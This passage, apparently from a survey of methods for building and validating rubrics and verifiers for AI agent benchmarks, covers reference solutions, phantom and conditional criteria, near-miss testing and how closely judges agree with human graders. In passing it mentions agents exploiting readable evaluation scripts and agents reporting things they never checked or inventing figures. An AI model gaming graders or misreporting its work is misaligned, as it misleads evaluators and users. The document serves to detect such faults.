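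Rubric authors can catch many of these faults in advance by using the rubric to grade attempts whose correct verdict they already know, and by checking that experts agree on that verdict.

| Test | Faults it exposes | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution must pass | Impossible, contradictory or unstated requirements | Criteria that fit only the reference's own route |
| An attempt that does nothing must fail | Credit for the starting state | Credit for plausible but wrong work |
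| Two experts must reach the same verdict independently | Vague wording | Assumptions that both experts share |
| Labelled near misses must get the right verdicts | Criteria that are slightly too loose or too strict | Mistakes that nobody thought to include |

### Reference solutions and empty attempts

A reference solution is an output that the author knows to be correct, so if it fails, the task or the grader has a fault. The reference solution should do only what the instructions say, because one that does more can pass despite a fault. In METR's tasks, a solution that exactly reached the threshold would have exposed the fault, but one that exceeded it would have passed.

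It also matters how the author produced the reference solution. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents run simulated experiments, and 30 of its tasks ask them to determine an unknown quantity. Its reference solution uses the same interface and instruments as the agents, has no access to the hidden parameters, and still produces answers within the tolerance on all 30. A solution that copied the hidden answers would show that the grader accepts the right numbers, but not that an agent can find them.

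A single reference covers only one route. In the refund example, a reference that calls verify_identity would get full marks, and the author might never notice that the rubric penalises run C for using another accepted tool. A second reference, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, makes this error easier to catch.

A task that no agent ever passes is another warning sign. Anthropic says that with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many attempts usually means that the task is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audits the records behind Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The records cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 attempts. On 125 tasks, no agent achieved an honest pass. Some of these tasks may be too hard for current agents, but others may have unclear instructions, a broken reference solution, an unreliable environment or a faulty verifier.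 The pass rate can't distinguish between these causes, so the audit needs other evidence, including runs with the reference solution and with an empty one. Designers who want hard tasks have a particular reason to check, because they could mistake a broken task for a very hard one.

Grading an empty attempt can show that a rubric passes work it should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks on which an agent that returned nothing counted as successful, although it could neither look up information nor interpret ticket rules. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request. If a customer isn't entitled to a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass a check of the database's final state.

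Rubrics have the same problem when they give points for avoiding forbidden actions. An agent that never starts the task meets the criteria "deletes no other events" and "sends no messages to outsiders". If each criterion has a weight of 0.15, the agent scores 0.3. Turning both into gates removes this credit.

*EmbodiedLab* also tested how often guessing would succeed. The best single answer an agent could give without running an experiment is within the tolerance in only 4% of instances on average.

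Trial runs can reveal faults that a task's author didn't anticipate. Before adding a task, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several frontier agents on it and reviews the transcripts for shortcuts, such as an evaluation script that the agent can read, and for signs that the task has more than one reasonable answer. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) uses a separate checking agent, which rebuilds each task's environment twice to see whether it starts in the same state. The checking agent gives each task a weighted score out of 100, and tasks that score above 80 enter the benchmark. Depending on the weights, a task might fail one check and still be included.

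Anthropic's standard for avoiding vague wording is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict and be able to pass the task themselves. Attempting the task exposes requirements that exist only in the grader. One audit found that when a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail despite following the instructions. An expert given the same instructions might well save the script elsewhere and fail too.

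Expert rubrics need these tests as well. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) wanted to use existing expert rubrics as a standard for judging generated ones, but they left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because some criteria were vague and the requirements for numerical precision were inconsistent. They also found that expert-written answers in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, didn't score highly under its own physician-written rubrics. Either the answers are weak or the rubrics include things that a good answer can leave out, and someone has to read both to find out which.

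### The CORE-Bench correction

Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Besides the overly strict number matching, an Anthropic researcher found ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly because their results vary randomly. Running the reference solution several times would probably have exposed the random tasks.

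Anthropic reports only the combined effect of correcting these faults and using a less constrained scaffold (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools). The two effects can be partly separated using the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the original scaffold and the page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, lists 77.78% for the same model. If the second figure comes from the original grading, as seems likely, the scaffold added about 36 points and the corrections about 17. With the original scaffold, the corrections might have added more or less than 17 points.

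The *CORE-Bench Hard* page says that Opus 4.5 does far better with the new scaffold, Claude Code, "especially after fixing a few grading errors via manual scoring". Sayash Kapoor, who runs the leaderboard, wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the team spent three days validating the result. The team had published the earlier, much lower score the week before.

### Common faults in generated rubrics

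Microsoft's Universal Verifier grades agents that operate websites, and it agrees with human graders about as often as they agree with each other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the rubric faults they found while building the verifier. They estimate from its development history that better rubric design produced about half of the improvement in its agreement with human graders, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

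Phantom criteria are requirements that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. One user asked an agent to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify. The generated rubric also required ticket information, event links and Spotify URLs. Suppose the real requirements are worth 4 points and the phantom ones 3. An agent that does everything the user asked and nothing more scores 4/7, or 0.57, below the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues use as the threshold for a successful process. To prevent this, they tell the rubric generator to include only what the task requires. Scoring a reference solution with the rubric reveals phantom criteria if the solution's author has seen the request but not the rubric.

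Cascading errors occur when several criteria depend on the same early step. Take a request to find the cheapest hotel in the neighbourhood around a museum, with five criteria worth 0.2 each:

1. The agent identifies the right neighbourhood.
2. It searches for hotels in that neighbourhood.
3. It picks the cheapest hotel there.
4. It reports that hotel's price.
5. It doesn't book anything.

Suppose one agent gets the neighbourhood wrong but then searches, compares and reports prices accurately. It fails the first criterion and the three that depend on it, each worth 0.2, so it scores 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. Another agent names the right neighbourhood and then gives up. It meets the first and last criteria, so it scores 0.4, twice the first agent's score.

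Rosset and colleagues grade each later criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point. The careful agent then loses only 0.2 and scores 0.8, while the agent that gave up still scores 0.4. A rubric writer can test for cascading errors by putting one deliberate mistake into a correct attempt and counting the criteria that fail.

The user still has a hotel in the wrong place, so it would be wrong to take the 0.8 to mean that the task was nearly done. The Universal Verifier therefore also reports a separate pass-or-fail verdict on the outcome, and this attempt would fail.

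Early versions of Rosset and colleagues' verifier wrote and scored the rubric in a single model call. The model fitted the criteria to the attempt, either making them lenient enough for the agent to meet or describing what the agent had done. The model now writes the rubric from the task alone, and a separate call then scores the attempt. An author can check for this fault by writing one rubric after seeing a failed attempt and one without seeing it, then comparing the scores the attempt gets under each.

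Some problems are hard to predict without seeing the attempt. One agent that was asked to compare shipping options also put the product in the cart. The Universal Verifier checks for unrequested side effects like this in a separate pass and adds penalties for them.

Conditional criteria apply only in some circumstances. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or non-organic ones if those are unavailable, a naive rubric has one criterion for each kind. An agent that follows the instructions can meet only one of them, so it gets half marks. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional when it writes the rubric, and decides which ones apply from the evidence in the attempt:

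process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

The evidence should come from the shop's website, not the agent's own report, because an agent could say without checking that the organic blueberries had sold out. Testing this rubric takes two reference solutions, one for when the organic blueberries are in stock and one for when they are sold out.

### Testing checks against near misses

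Mehta and colleagues' rubric authors edit a reference response by hand and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, automate a similar test for office tasks. One of their examples is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A check that only looks for the file would pass it. Their system, developed at Huawei, works as follows:

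1. Three models draft requirements from the task alone, then revise them after looking at a few initial attempts.
2. Another model turns each requirement into a check, which is either code or a question for a judge. For the report, the check recalculates the rate from the source data and records the expected and observed values.
3. The system creates test cases for the checks. Control cases should pass, error cases break a particular requirement, and boundary cases are near misses. Other models label the cases without seeing the checks.
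4. When a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair and tests it on all the cases collected so far.
5. When it finds no more failures or runs out of budget, it freezes the checks, and the agent starts using them.

The system accepts a repair only if it fixes at least one new failure and every case that the checks already got right stays right. If the checks get 16 of 20 cases right, the system rejects a repair that fixes three cases and breaks one, even though the total would rise to 18. It would accept a repair that fixes one case and breaks none, for a total of 17. This rule stops later repairs from undoing earlier ones. It can also stall the process, because a single case on which the checks can't reach a verdict blocks every repair until someone resolves it.

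The procedure depends on labels from models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues didn't measure. If a check agrees with a wrong label, the system will reject any repair that corrects the check. If all three drafting models omit a requirement, the later steps may never test for it.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on 50 tasks from WorkBuddy Bench Office and 104 from Claw-Eval, using pairs of attempts that the benchmarks' own graders had ranked. The checks either agreed with the graders' ranking or scored the two attempts as tied in 82.3% of pairs on the first benchmark and 80.5% on the second. The system may have had access to some of these attempts while building the checks, so the percentages could be lower on new attempts.

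The agent also used the checks to revise its work, and a panel of models used them to choose among several candidates. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy and from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval. The average score rose by 2.0 points on Claw-Eval and 1.2 points on WorkBuddy, but the WorkBuddy gain has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 4.0, so it may not be real.

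Always delivering the revised version raised consistency further, to 56.0% and 87.5%, but lowered the average scores. The whole system makes many more model calls than an ordinary run, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison at equal compute. These results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from testing the checks.

### Finding unnecessary criteria

A criterion can be clear, achievable and easy to grade, and still be unrelated to the quality of an answer. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing answers that meet a proposed criterion with answers that don't.

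In one example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer checks the options in at least two separate steps. A simple test would take an answer that meets this criterion, edit it so that it no longer does, and compare the two. But the edit removes the whole explanation and leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the original looks better and the criterion seems useful.

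Yang and colleagues therefore add a second comparison. A model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits it to comply. In one example, the first answer is "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and complying means splitting this explanation into two steps. That doesn't improve the answer, so the system rejects the criterion. It accepts a criterion only if complying makes the answer better in both comparisons.

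They also tested whether models can spot a bad criterion by reading the rubric. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked two models which version was better. When the models compared the rubric texts, they chose correctly 15% to 72% of the time, and less than half the time in five of the six tests. When they compared answers written to fit each rubric, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time. Asking a model to look for bad criteria by reading a rubric is therefore a weak test, perhaps because an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough.

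Rubrics from the full procedure identified the better of two answers 79.2% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one pass. In the main experiments, the same model proposes the criteria, writes the answers and compares them, so a criterion it wrongly treats as important may well remain in the rubric.

### Model-written and human-written rubrics

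*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators separately wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Judges then tried to pick the answer that people preferred, using no rubric, their own rubric, or the human one.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
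|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges chose the better of two answers more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The difference was 22 to 28 percentage points, on a task where guessing would give 50%, and the stronger judges gained almost as much as the weaker ones. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the benchmark is weighted towards difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Human rubrics may also have an advantage when the goal is to predict human preferences.

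Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but a criterion can be valid even if the annotators left it out. Generating more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubric.

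A model-written rubric can reverse the ranking that a human-written one would give. In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to define which cases it covers. The model's rubric required full coverage and particular software libraries, so an honest partial solution lost to one that falsely claimed to handle everything. Anyone who tried to write a reference solution for the model's rubric would have discovered the problem.

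Tkachenko and colleagues build several tests into the writing process. Their system, from the company Handshake AI, starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It adds missing criteria from the other drafts and from the request itself. A model then writes deliberately bad answers that might still pass the rubric, a reviewer lists their defects, and the system adds criteria for any defects the rubric missed. The system also looks for omissions in an answer that meets every criterion. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model's answers meet noticeably more often than the strong model's. This last step could remove a useful criterion if the criterion catches a mistake that the strong model makes and the weak one doesn't.

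To measure quality, the team ranked eight answers to each task with the generated rubric and with an expert one, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. Across four benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.36 for the selected draft, 0.41 after one round of changes and 0.43 after two, which is still far from perfect agreement. In the first round, testing with deliberately bad answers raised the correlation more than any other step, which is some evidence that testing against known failures is worth the effort. On the *RubricBench* pairs, the finished rubrics gave the preferred answer the higher score 59.8% of the time, even though the team counted only pairs with clearly different scores.

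These comparisons all use single answers, so the gap could be larger or smaller for agents' trajectories. The closest evidence for agents comes from Rosset and colleagues, who had an AI coding agent rewrite the Universal Verifier's prompts from scratch, including the instructions for generating rubrics. The agent reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly made small changes in response to individual errors, whereas the expert noticed that the verifier was failing many attempts over trivia and wrote a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it improved them.

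## Agreement between rubric judges and human graders

Even a sound rubric gives wrong scores if the verifier misapplies it. In the two most detailed comparisons of verifiers with human graders, Dücker and colleagues tested four verifiers on banking tasks, and Rosset and colleagues tested their own Universal Verifier on web tasks.

### Four verifiers on banking work

Dücker and colleagues' dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains one agent's attempt at each of 24 banking tasks. Two practising investment bankers independently opened the files and marked each of the 2,464 criteria as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa = 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

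The four verifiers differ mainly in the evidence that reaches the judge:

- AutoRubric gives the judge the full trajectory, with every tool call and result, but not the finished files. It makes a separate model call for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe the framework.
- Archipelago compares the file system before and after the attempt and extracts the contents of the documents that changed. The judge reads this snapshot and can't open the files.
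- Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed workflow, in which it locates and reads files with its own tools.
- Gandalf, the team's own verifier, is an agent that works inside the environment where the attempt took place. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and which calculations to run. It can't alter the work it is grading.

The team also ran all four on an internal dataset called OpenClaw, which has 396 criteria from 24 personal-assistant tasks such as messaging contacts and managing a calendar. The table gives results with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Costs are for grading all 24 tasks once.

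| Verifier | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks | Cost, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

The team calculated F1 for the unmet criteria, so a verifier scores well only if it finds real faults without raising many false alarms. The usual F1 favors lenient judges. On banking, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864, Archipelago's 0.852 and Agent-as-a-Judge's 0.702, with the difference between the first two within the margin of error. On the assistant tasks, Gandalf scored 0.955, AutoRubric 0.934, Archipelago 0.842 and Agent-as-a-Judge 0.827. Most of the criteria in these tasks are unmet, so a verifier that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.747. Agent-as-a-Judge scored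 exactly that with GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge.

### Why the file snapshot failed on assistant tasks

Archipelago was nearly as accurate as Gandalf on the banking tasks but made four times as many errors on the assistant tasks. Banking agents deliver spreadsheets and presentations, so most of the evidence is in files, and the extracted contents are usually enough to grade the work. An assistant's work is often a change inside an application, such as a sent message or a new calendar event, which a snapshot of files may not show.

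The errors fit this explanation. Human graders marked 160 of the 396 assistant criteria as met, and Archipelago rejected about 80 of those. It wrongly accepted only about 6 of the other 236. So nearly all its mistakes were failing agents for things they had done. AutoRubric can't open files either, but its judge can read the call that sent the message, which probably explains why it did much better here.

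On banking, the error rates also depend on the type of check:

| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a stated value with the source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Recompute a figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Apply accounting conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
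| Check disclosures and narrative claims | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Trace a value between two places | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Inspect fonts, layout and branding | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

Gandalf's lead over Archipelago was largest on criteria about dates and the order of periods. It had little or no advantage over Archipelago and AutoRubric on criteria about layout or about tracing a value from one place to another, and every verifier was wrong at least 14% of the time on each of these two kinds. Rubric authors can expect noisy verdicts on both, whichever verifier is used.

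### Extra tools, guidance and cost

Gandalf's judge normally has two further aids on banking tasks. It can query the same market-data and company-filing tools as the agent, and it receives a written guide to banking conventions. Dücker and colleagues switched each aid on and off. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, and they could not distinguish either aid's effect on it from zero. The guide did make the judge stricter, raising the share of criteria marked as unmet by 2.2 percentage points, so the judge caught more real faults but also raised more false alarms.

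The data tools may have been redundant. The agent had usually saved the relevant market data in its workspace, where the judge could read it, and many criteria already contain the answer, for example "within ±5% of $102.1bn". All four versions of Gandalf also kept access to the files and a terminal, so the experiment didn't test the effect of that access, which is probably the most valuable part of the design.

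Like Gandalf, RewardKit, a verifier that another team developed at about the same time, puts an agent inside the environment. With four different judge models, RewardKit's F1 on banking was within about 0.01 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. Most of Gandalf's accuracy therefore probably comes from this shared approach rather than from the details of its design.

Grading each criterion separately is expensive. When Gandalf graded 64 criteria per session, its F1 was 0.858 and a full pass cost $9.87. With 16 per session, F1 was 0.880 and the cost was $25.72; with 4, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was $71.85. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory to the judge again for every criterion. Grading a single banking task this way with GPT-5.4 cost $189, while the model calls that produced all 24 attempts cost $14.36.

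### Two verifiers with the same F1 can make opposite mistakes

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Gandalf passed about 115 of the 831 criteria that the bankers had failed, a false positive rate of 14%, and failed 111 of the 1,633 that they had passed, or 7%. With GPT-6.1-Sol as the judge, the false positive rate fell to about 3%, but Gandalf failed 16% of the criteria that the bankers had passed. F1 was similar, at 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol.

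A developer filtering training data would probably prefer the second judge, since they can replace a good attempt that it rejects. In a benchmark, the second judge would make agents look worse than they are. Many papers report only overall agreement or F1, which don't show this difference.

### How the Universal Verifier scores a web task

Web tasks leave a different kind of evidence, mainly a long series of screenshots. The important one may be anywhere in the series, and a judge that receives all of them at once can miss it. Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier around this problem. One of their examples is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier works as follows:

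1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone. Here it has three criteria: identifying the product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent has permission to go.
2. A first scoring pass uses only the agent's recorded actions and text, without screenshots.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. Early screenshots matter most for identifying the product, and late ones for the purchase.
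4. For each criterion, the verifier selects the few most relevant screenshots, and a model extracts the evidence from them.
5. The verifier decides which conditional criteria apply and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that the screenshots contradict.
6. It scores the rubric again with the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
7. It looks for side effects the user didn't ask for and deducts points for them. This completes the process score.
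8. A separate call gives the outcome verdict, which is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier can repeat the last three steps several times, then take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict. Finally, it locates and classifies the agent's mistakes. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria needs 65 model calls, most of which can run in parallel.

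Scoring an attempt both with and without screenshots helps expose invented facts. One agent opened the right paper but reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard metric by 6.2%, when the abstract gave 2.8%. A grader checking whether the agent visited the right page could easily miss this error.

As with the payment outage in the refund example, an agent blocked by a CAPTCHA can get full process credit for acting correctly and reporting the problem clearly, but it still fails on outcome.

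### Agreement on outcome and process

The team tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of attempts by a small web agent, Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators supplied by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two annotators per attempt. The annotators judged process and outcome separately, and a process score of at least 0.8 counts as a success.

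| | Outcome, internal set | Outcome, external set | Process, internal set | Process, external set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, verifier and humans | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Kappa between humans | not reported | 0.53–0.57 | not reported | 0.36–0.45 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 32% | 31% | 24% | 29% |

The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that the verifier marks as failed. By these figures, the Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed outcome, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones.

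Two older judges were much more lenient. When judging outcomes, WebVoyager's judge, which uses GPT-4o, had false positive rates of 45% and 60% on the two sets, and WebJudge, which uses o4-mini, had rates of 22% and 40%. Suppose a developer uses a judge to select training data from 1,000 attempts, 300 of which succeeded. At the external set's rates, the Universal Verifier would keep 207 successes and 56 failures, so 21% of the training data would be failed attempts. WebVoyager's judge would keep 264 successes and 420 failures, so 61% would be failed attempts.

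The Universal Verifier uses a newer model, GPT-5.2, so the team also tested the older judges with GPT-5.2. On the internal set, WebVoyager's false positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. Its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43, well short of the Universal Verifier's 0.64. The Universal Verifier's design therefore explains a good part of its advantage. Shared definitions of success may also contribute, since the internal annotators followed the team's own guidelines, while the older judges kept their original prompts.

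### Labels given before and after seeing the verdict

The external annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's scores. They then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and stated whether they agreed. The external figures in the table use the labels from this second step.

Against the annotators' initial blind labels, the verifier's kappa on outcome was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Under blind grading, the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for process, where the kappa was 0.43.

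After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, which matched the verifier's verdict. The published error rates imply that annotators counted about 30 of the 106 attempts as successes before reading it and about 17 afterwards. The verifier's apparent false negative rate fell from 62% to 35%, mostly because annotators had changed their labels to agree with it.

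Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that was asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent set the right filters, but the verifier detected a cheaper car still visible in the results. In another attempt, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but left it out of its answer. People miss such details in long recordings, so the second labels may well be more accurate.

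But they are weaker evidence of agreement, because an annotator who reads a confident explanation may defer to it. The experiment can't distinguish annotators who deferred from those who corrected a mistake. One way to do so would be to show some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict and count how many switched.

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts, so they could not defer to them. They had exactly the same information as the judge, however, and if that information omitted something important, the experts and the judge could reach the same wrong verdict.

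### Why graders disagree more about process

Grading the outcome means answering one question about how the task ended, while grading the process means deciding whether each step was reasonable given what the agent knew, how serious each mistake was, and how much the website was to blame. Suppose an agent searches once, finds nothing and stops. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, it should lose points for giving up too early, unless the item doesn't exist. Two careful graders could easily disagree about which of these happened.

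The 0.8 threshold for process scores adds to the problem. In the external set, two annotators' process scores for the same attempt differed by 0.21 on average. Scores of 0.75 and 0.85 are broadly in agreement, but the threshold turns them into a failure and a success. Kappa between annotators was 0.45 when they gave a direct yes-or-no judgment on process and 0.36 when the team applied the threshold to their scores. Reading the verifier's reasoning reduced the number of attempts on which they disagreed from 22 to 18 for outcome and from 29 to 28 for process.

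Agreement on process can be much higher for narrower questions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), experts scored 50 individual turns on four dimensions, such as whether the agent checked its results. Kappa was 0.874 between the experts and 0.851 between the experts and the judge. The experts had a practice session first, but so did Browserbase's annotators, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. One turn on one dimension is probably easier to judge than a whole attempt. Agreement was lowest on whether the agent checked its results, since people differ on how much checking is enough.

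### Differences between judge models

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges and did not promote a verifier of its own. Each judge received one output and one criterion at a time, for 1,615 criteria on research reports and 843 on coding trajectories. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so random guessing gives 50%.

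The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, while human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. The best models are therefore about as accurate as a trained person when the criteria are clearly written. The test is somewhat easier than everyday use because Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

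Weaker judges had particular trouble with criteria about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on whether the coding agent did what the task asked and 72.1% on whether it used its tools properly. GPT-OSS-20B scored 80.0% and 59.2%, respectively. To check a tool-use criterion, a judge may have to find every relevant call in a long trajectory, and trajectories average 49,000 tokens. A judge may therefore be reliable on success criteria but unreliable on tool-use criteria in the same rubric.

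Judges also differ in strictness. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same 931 criteria to reports from three research agents. The models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked the three agents in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's agent a score of 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared on one leaderboard, even if the rubric is identical.

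Recent GPT models are often strict judges. Changing the judge from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4 made both Gandalf and Archipelago reject more criteria that the bankers had passed. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, GPT-5.4 also rejected too much, and larger judge models didn't agree with people any better than smaller ones. Judges can also be too generous. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the most common disagreement was a judge giving full marks for a criterion that blinded human raters considered only partly met.

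Some benchmarks report higher agreement than either of the two main studies. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personal preferences, reports a kappa between its judge and human annotators of 0.89 for individual criteria and 0.94 for whole tasks, on 100 attempts. These figures don't establish that its judge is better than the Universal Verifier, because the tasks, criteria and evidence all differ.

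### The same run seen through a different record

All these tests give the judge one fixed record of each attempt. In practice, the record may leave steps out. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took about 2,200 test cases from four benchmarks, had seven models judge them, and then hid part of each record in one of three ways:

- Several tool calls appear as one higher-level action.
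- Part of the work appears as a job for another agent, without that agent's steps.
- A marker replaces the earlier history, and only recent events remain.

The attempts didn't change, so correct verdicts should have stayed correct. Judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when tool calls were merged, 30.9% when steps were delegated, and 20.3% when earlier history was missing.

These figures count a judge that declines to answer as a failure, which is harsh. If the decisive evidence is missing, declining may be the right response. The four ways of judging in the study differ greatly on this point, as the results for merged tool calls show:

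| Way of judging | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Correct verdicts that became no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Must check that the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| May ask for the hidden steps | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Sufficiency check, then a second audit | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Hiding part of the record also made the direct judges much more likely to start passing bad attempts than to start rejecting good ones. On the two benchmarks with clear pass-or-fail labels, they passed 41.3% of the bad attempts they had rejected when they had the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good attempts they had passed.

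Archipelago erred in the other direction when evidence was missing, probably because of how the question was worded. A judge tends to fail the agent when a criterion requires a message and the record contains none, but tends to pass it when asked whether the agent did anything unsafe and the record contains nothing unsafe. This is a particular problem for gates, because most of them forbid something. A verifier with an incomplete record could deny credit for real work and also miss the violations that the gates were meant to catch.

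Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but the restored evidence doesn't account for all of that. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 23% to 33% of them, while restoring the exact steps recovered 74% to 83%. Many of the original verdicts were also fragile. On ATBench, one of the safety benchmarks, most of the direct judges had a balanced accuracy between 55% and 62% even with the full record, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Stronger judges might lose fewer verdicts. The benchmarks use overall verdicts or preferences, and Sheshanarayana and Goli didn't test rubrics with many criteria.

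### Small samples and home-made verifiers

These results come from a small number of attempts. BankerVerifierBench has thousands of criteria but only 24 attempts, and criteria from the same attempt are often met or missed together. The Universal Verifier's 1% false positive rate comes from 59 failed attempts. Even if it had made no errors on them, a true rate of 5% would be plausible. Its 31% false negative rate on the external set comes from fewer than 20 successes. The verifier's kappa on outcome also varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts.

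In both main studies, the researchers tested their own verifier. Rosset and colleagues also used the internal set to improve theirs over 32 rounds of experiments, so it probably scores higher there than it would on new attempts. The external set is a fairer test, apart from the problem with its labels. Dücker and colleagues released the attempts, labels and code for the banking comparison, so outsiders can rerun it. Outsiders can't check the assistant tasks, which provide the strongest evidence against file snapshots.

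Human labels have errors too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 attempts that annotators had marked as successful for AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of judges for web tasks. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one of those 8, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

Neither team trained an agent on its verifier's scores, so it is unknown whether raising F1 from 0.85 to 0.89 would produce a better agent, or whether a low false positive rate would matter more.

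## The same agent runs graded by outcome and by rubric

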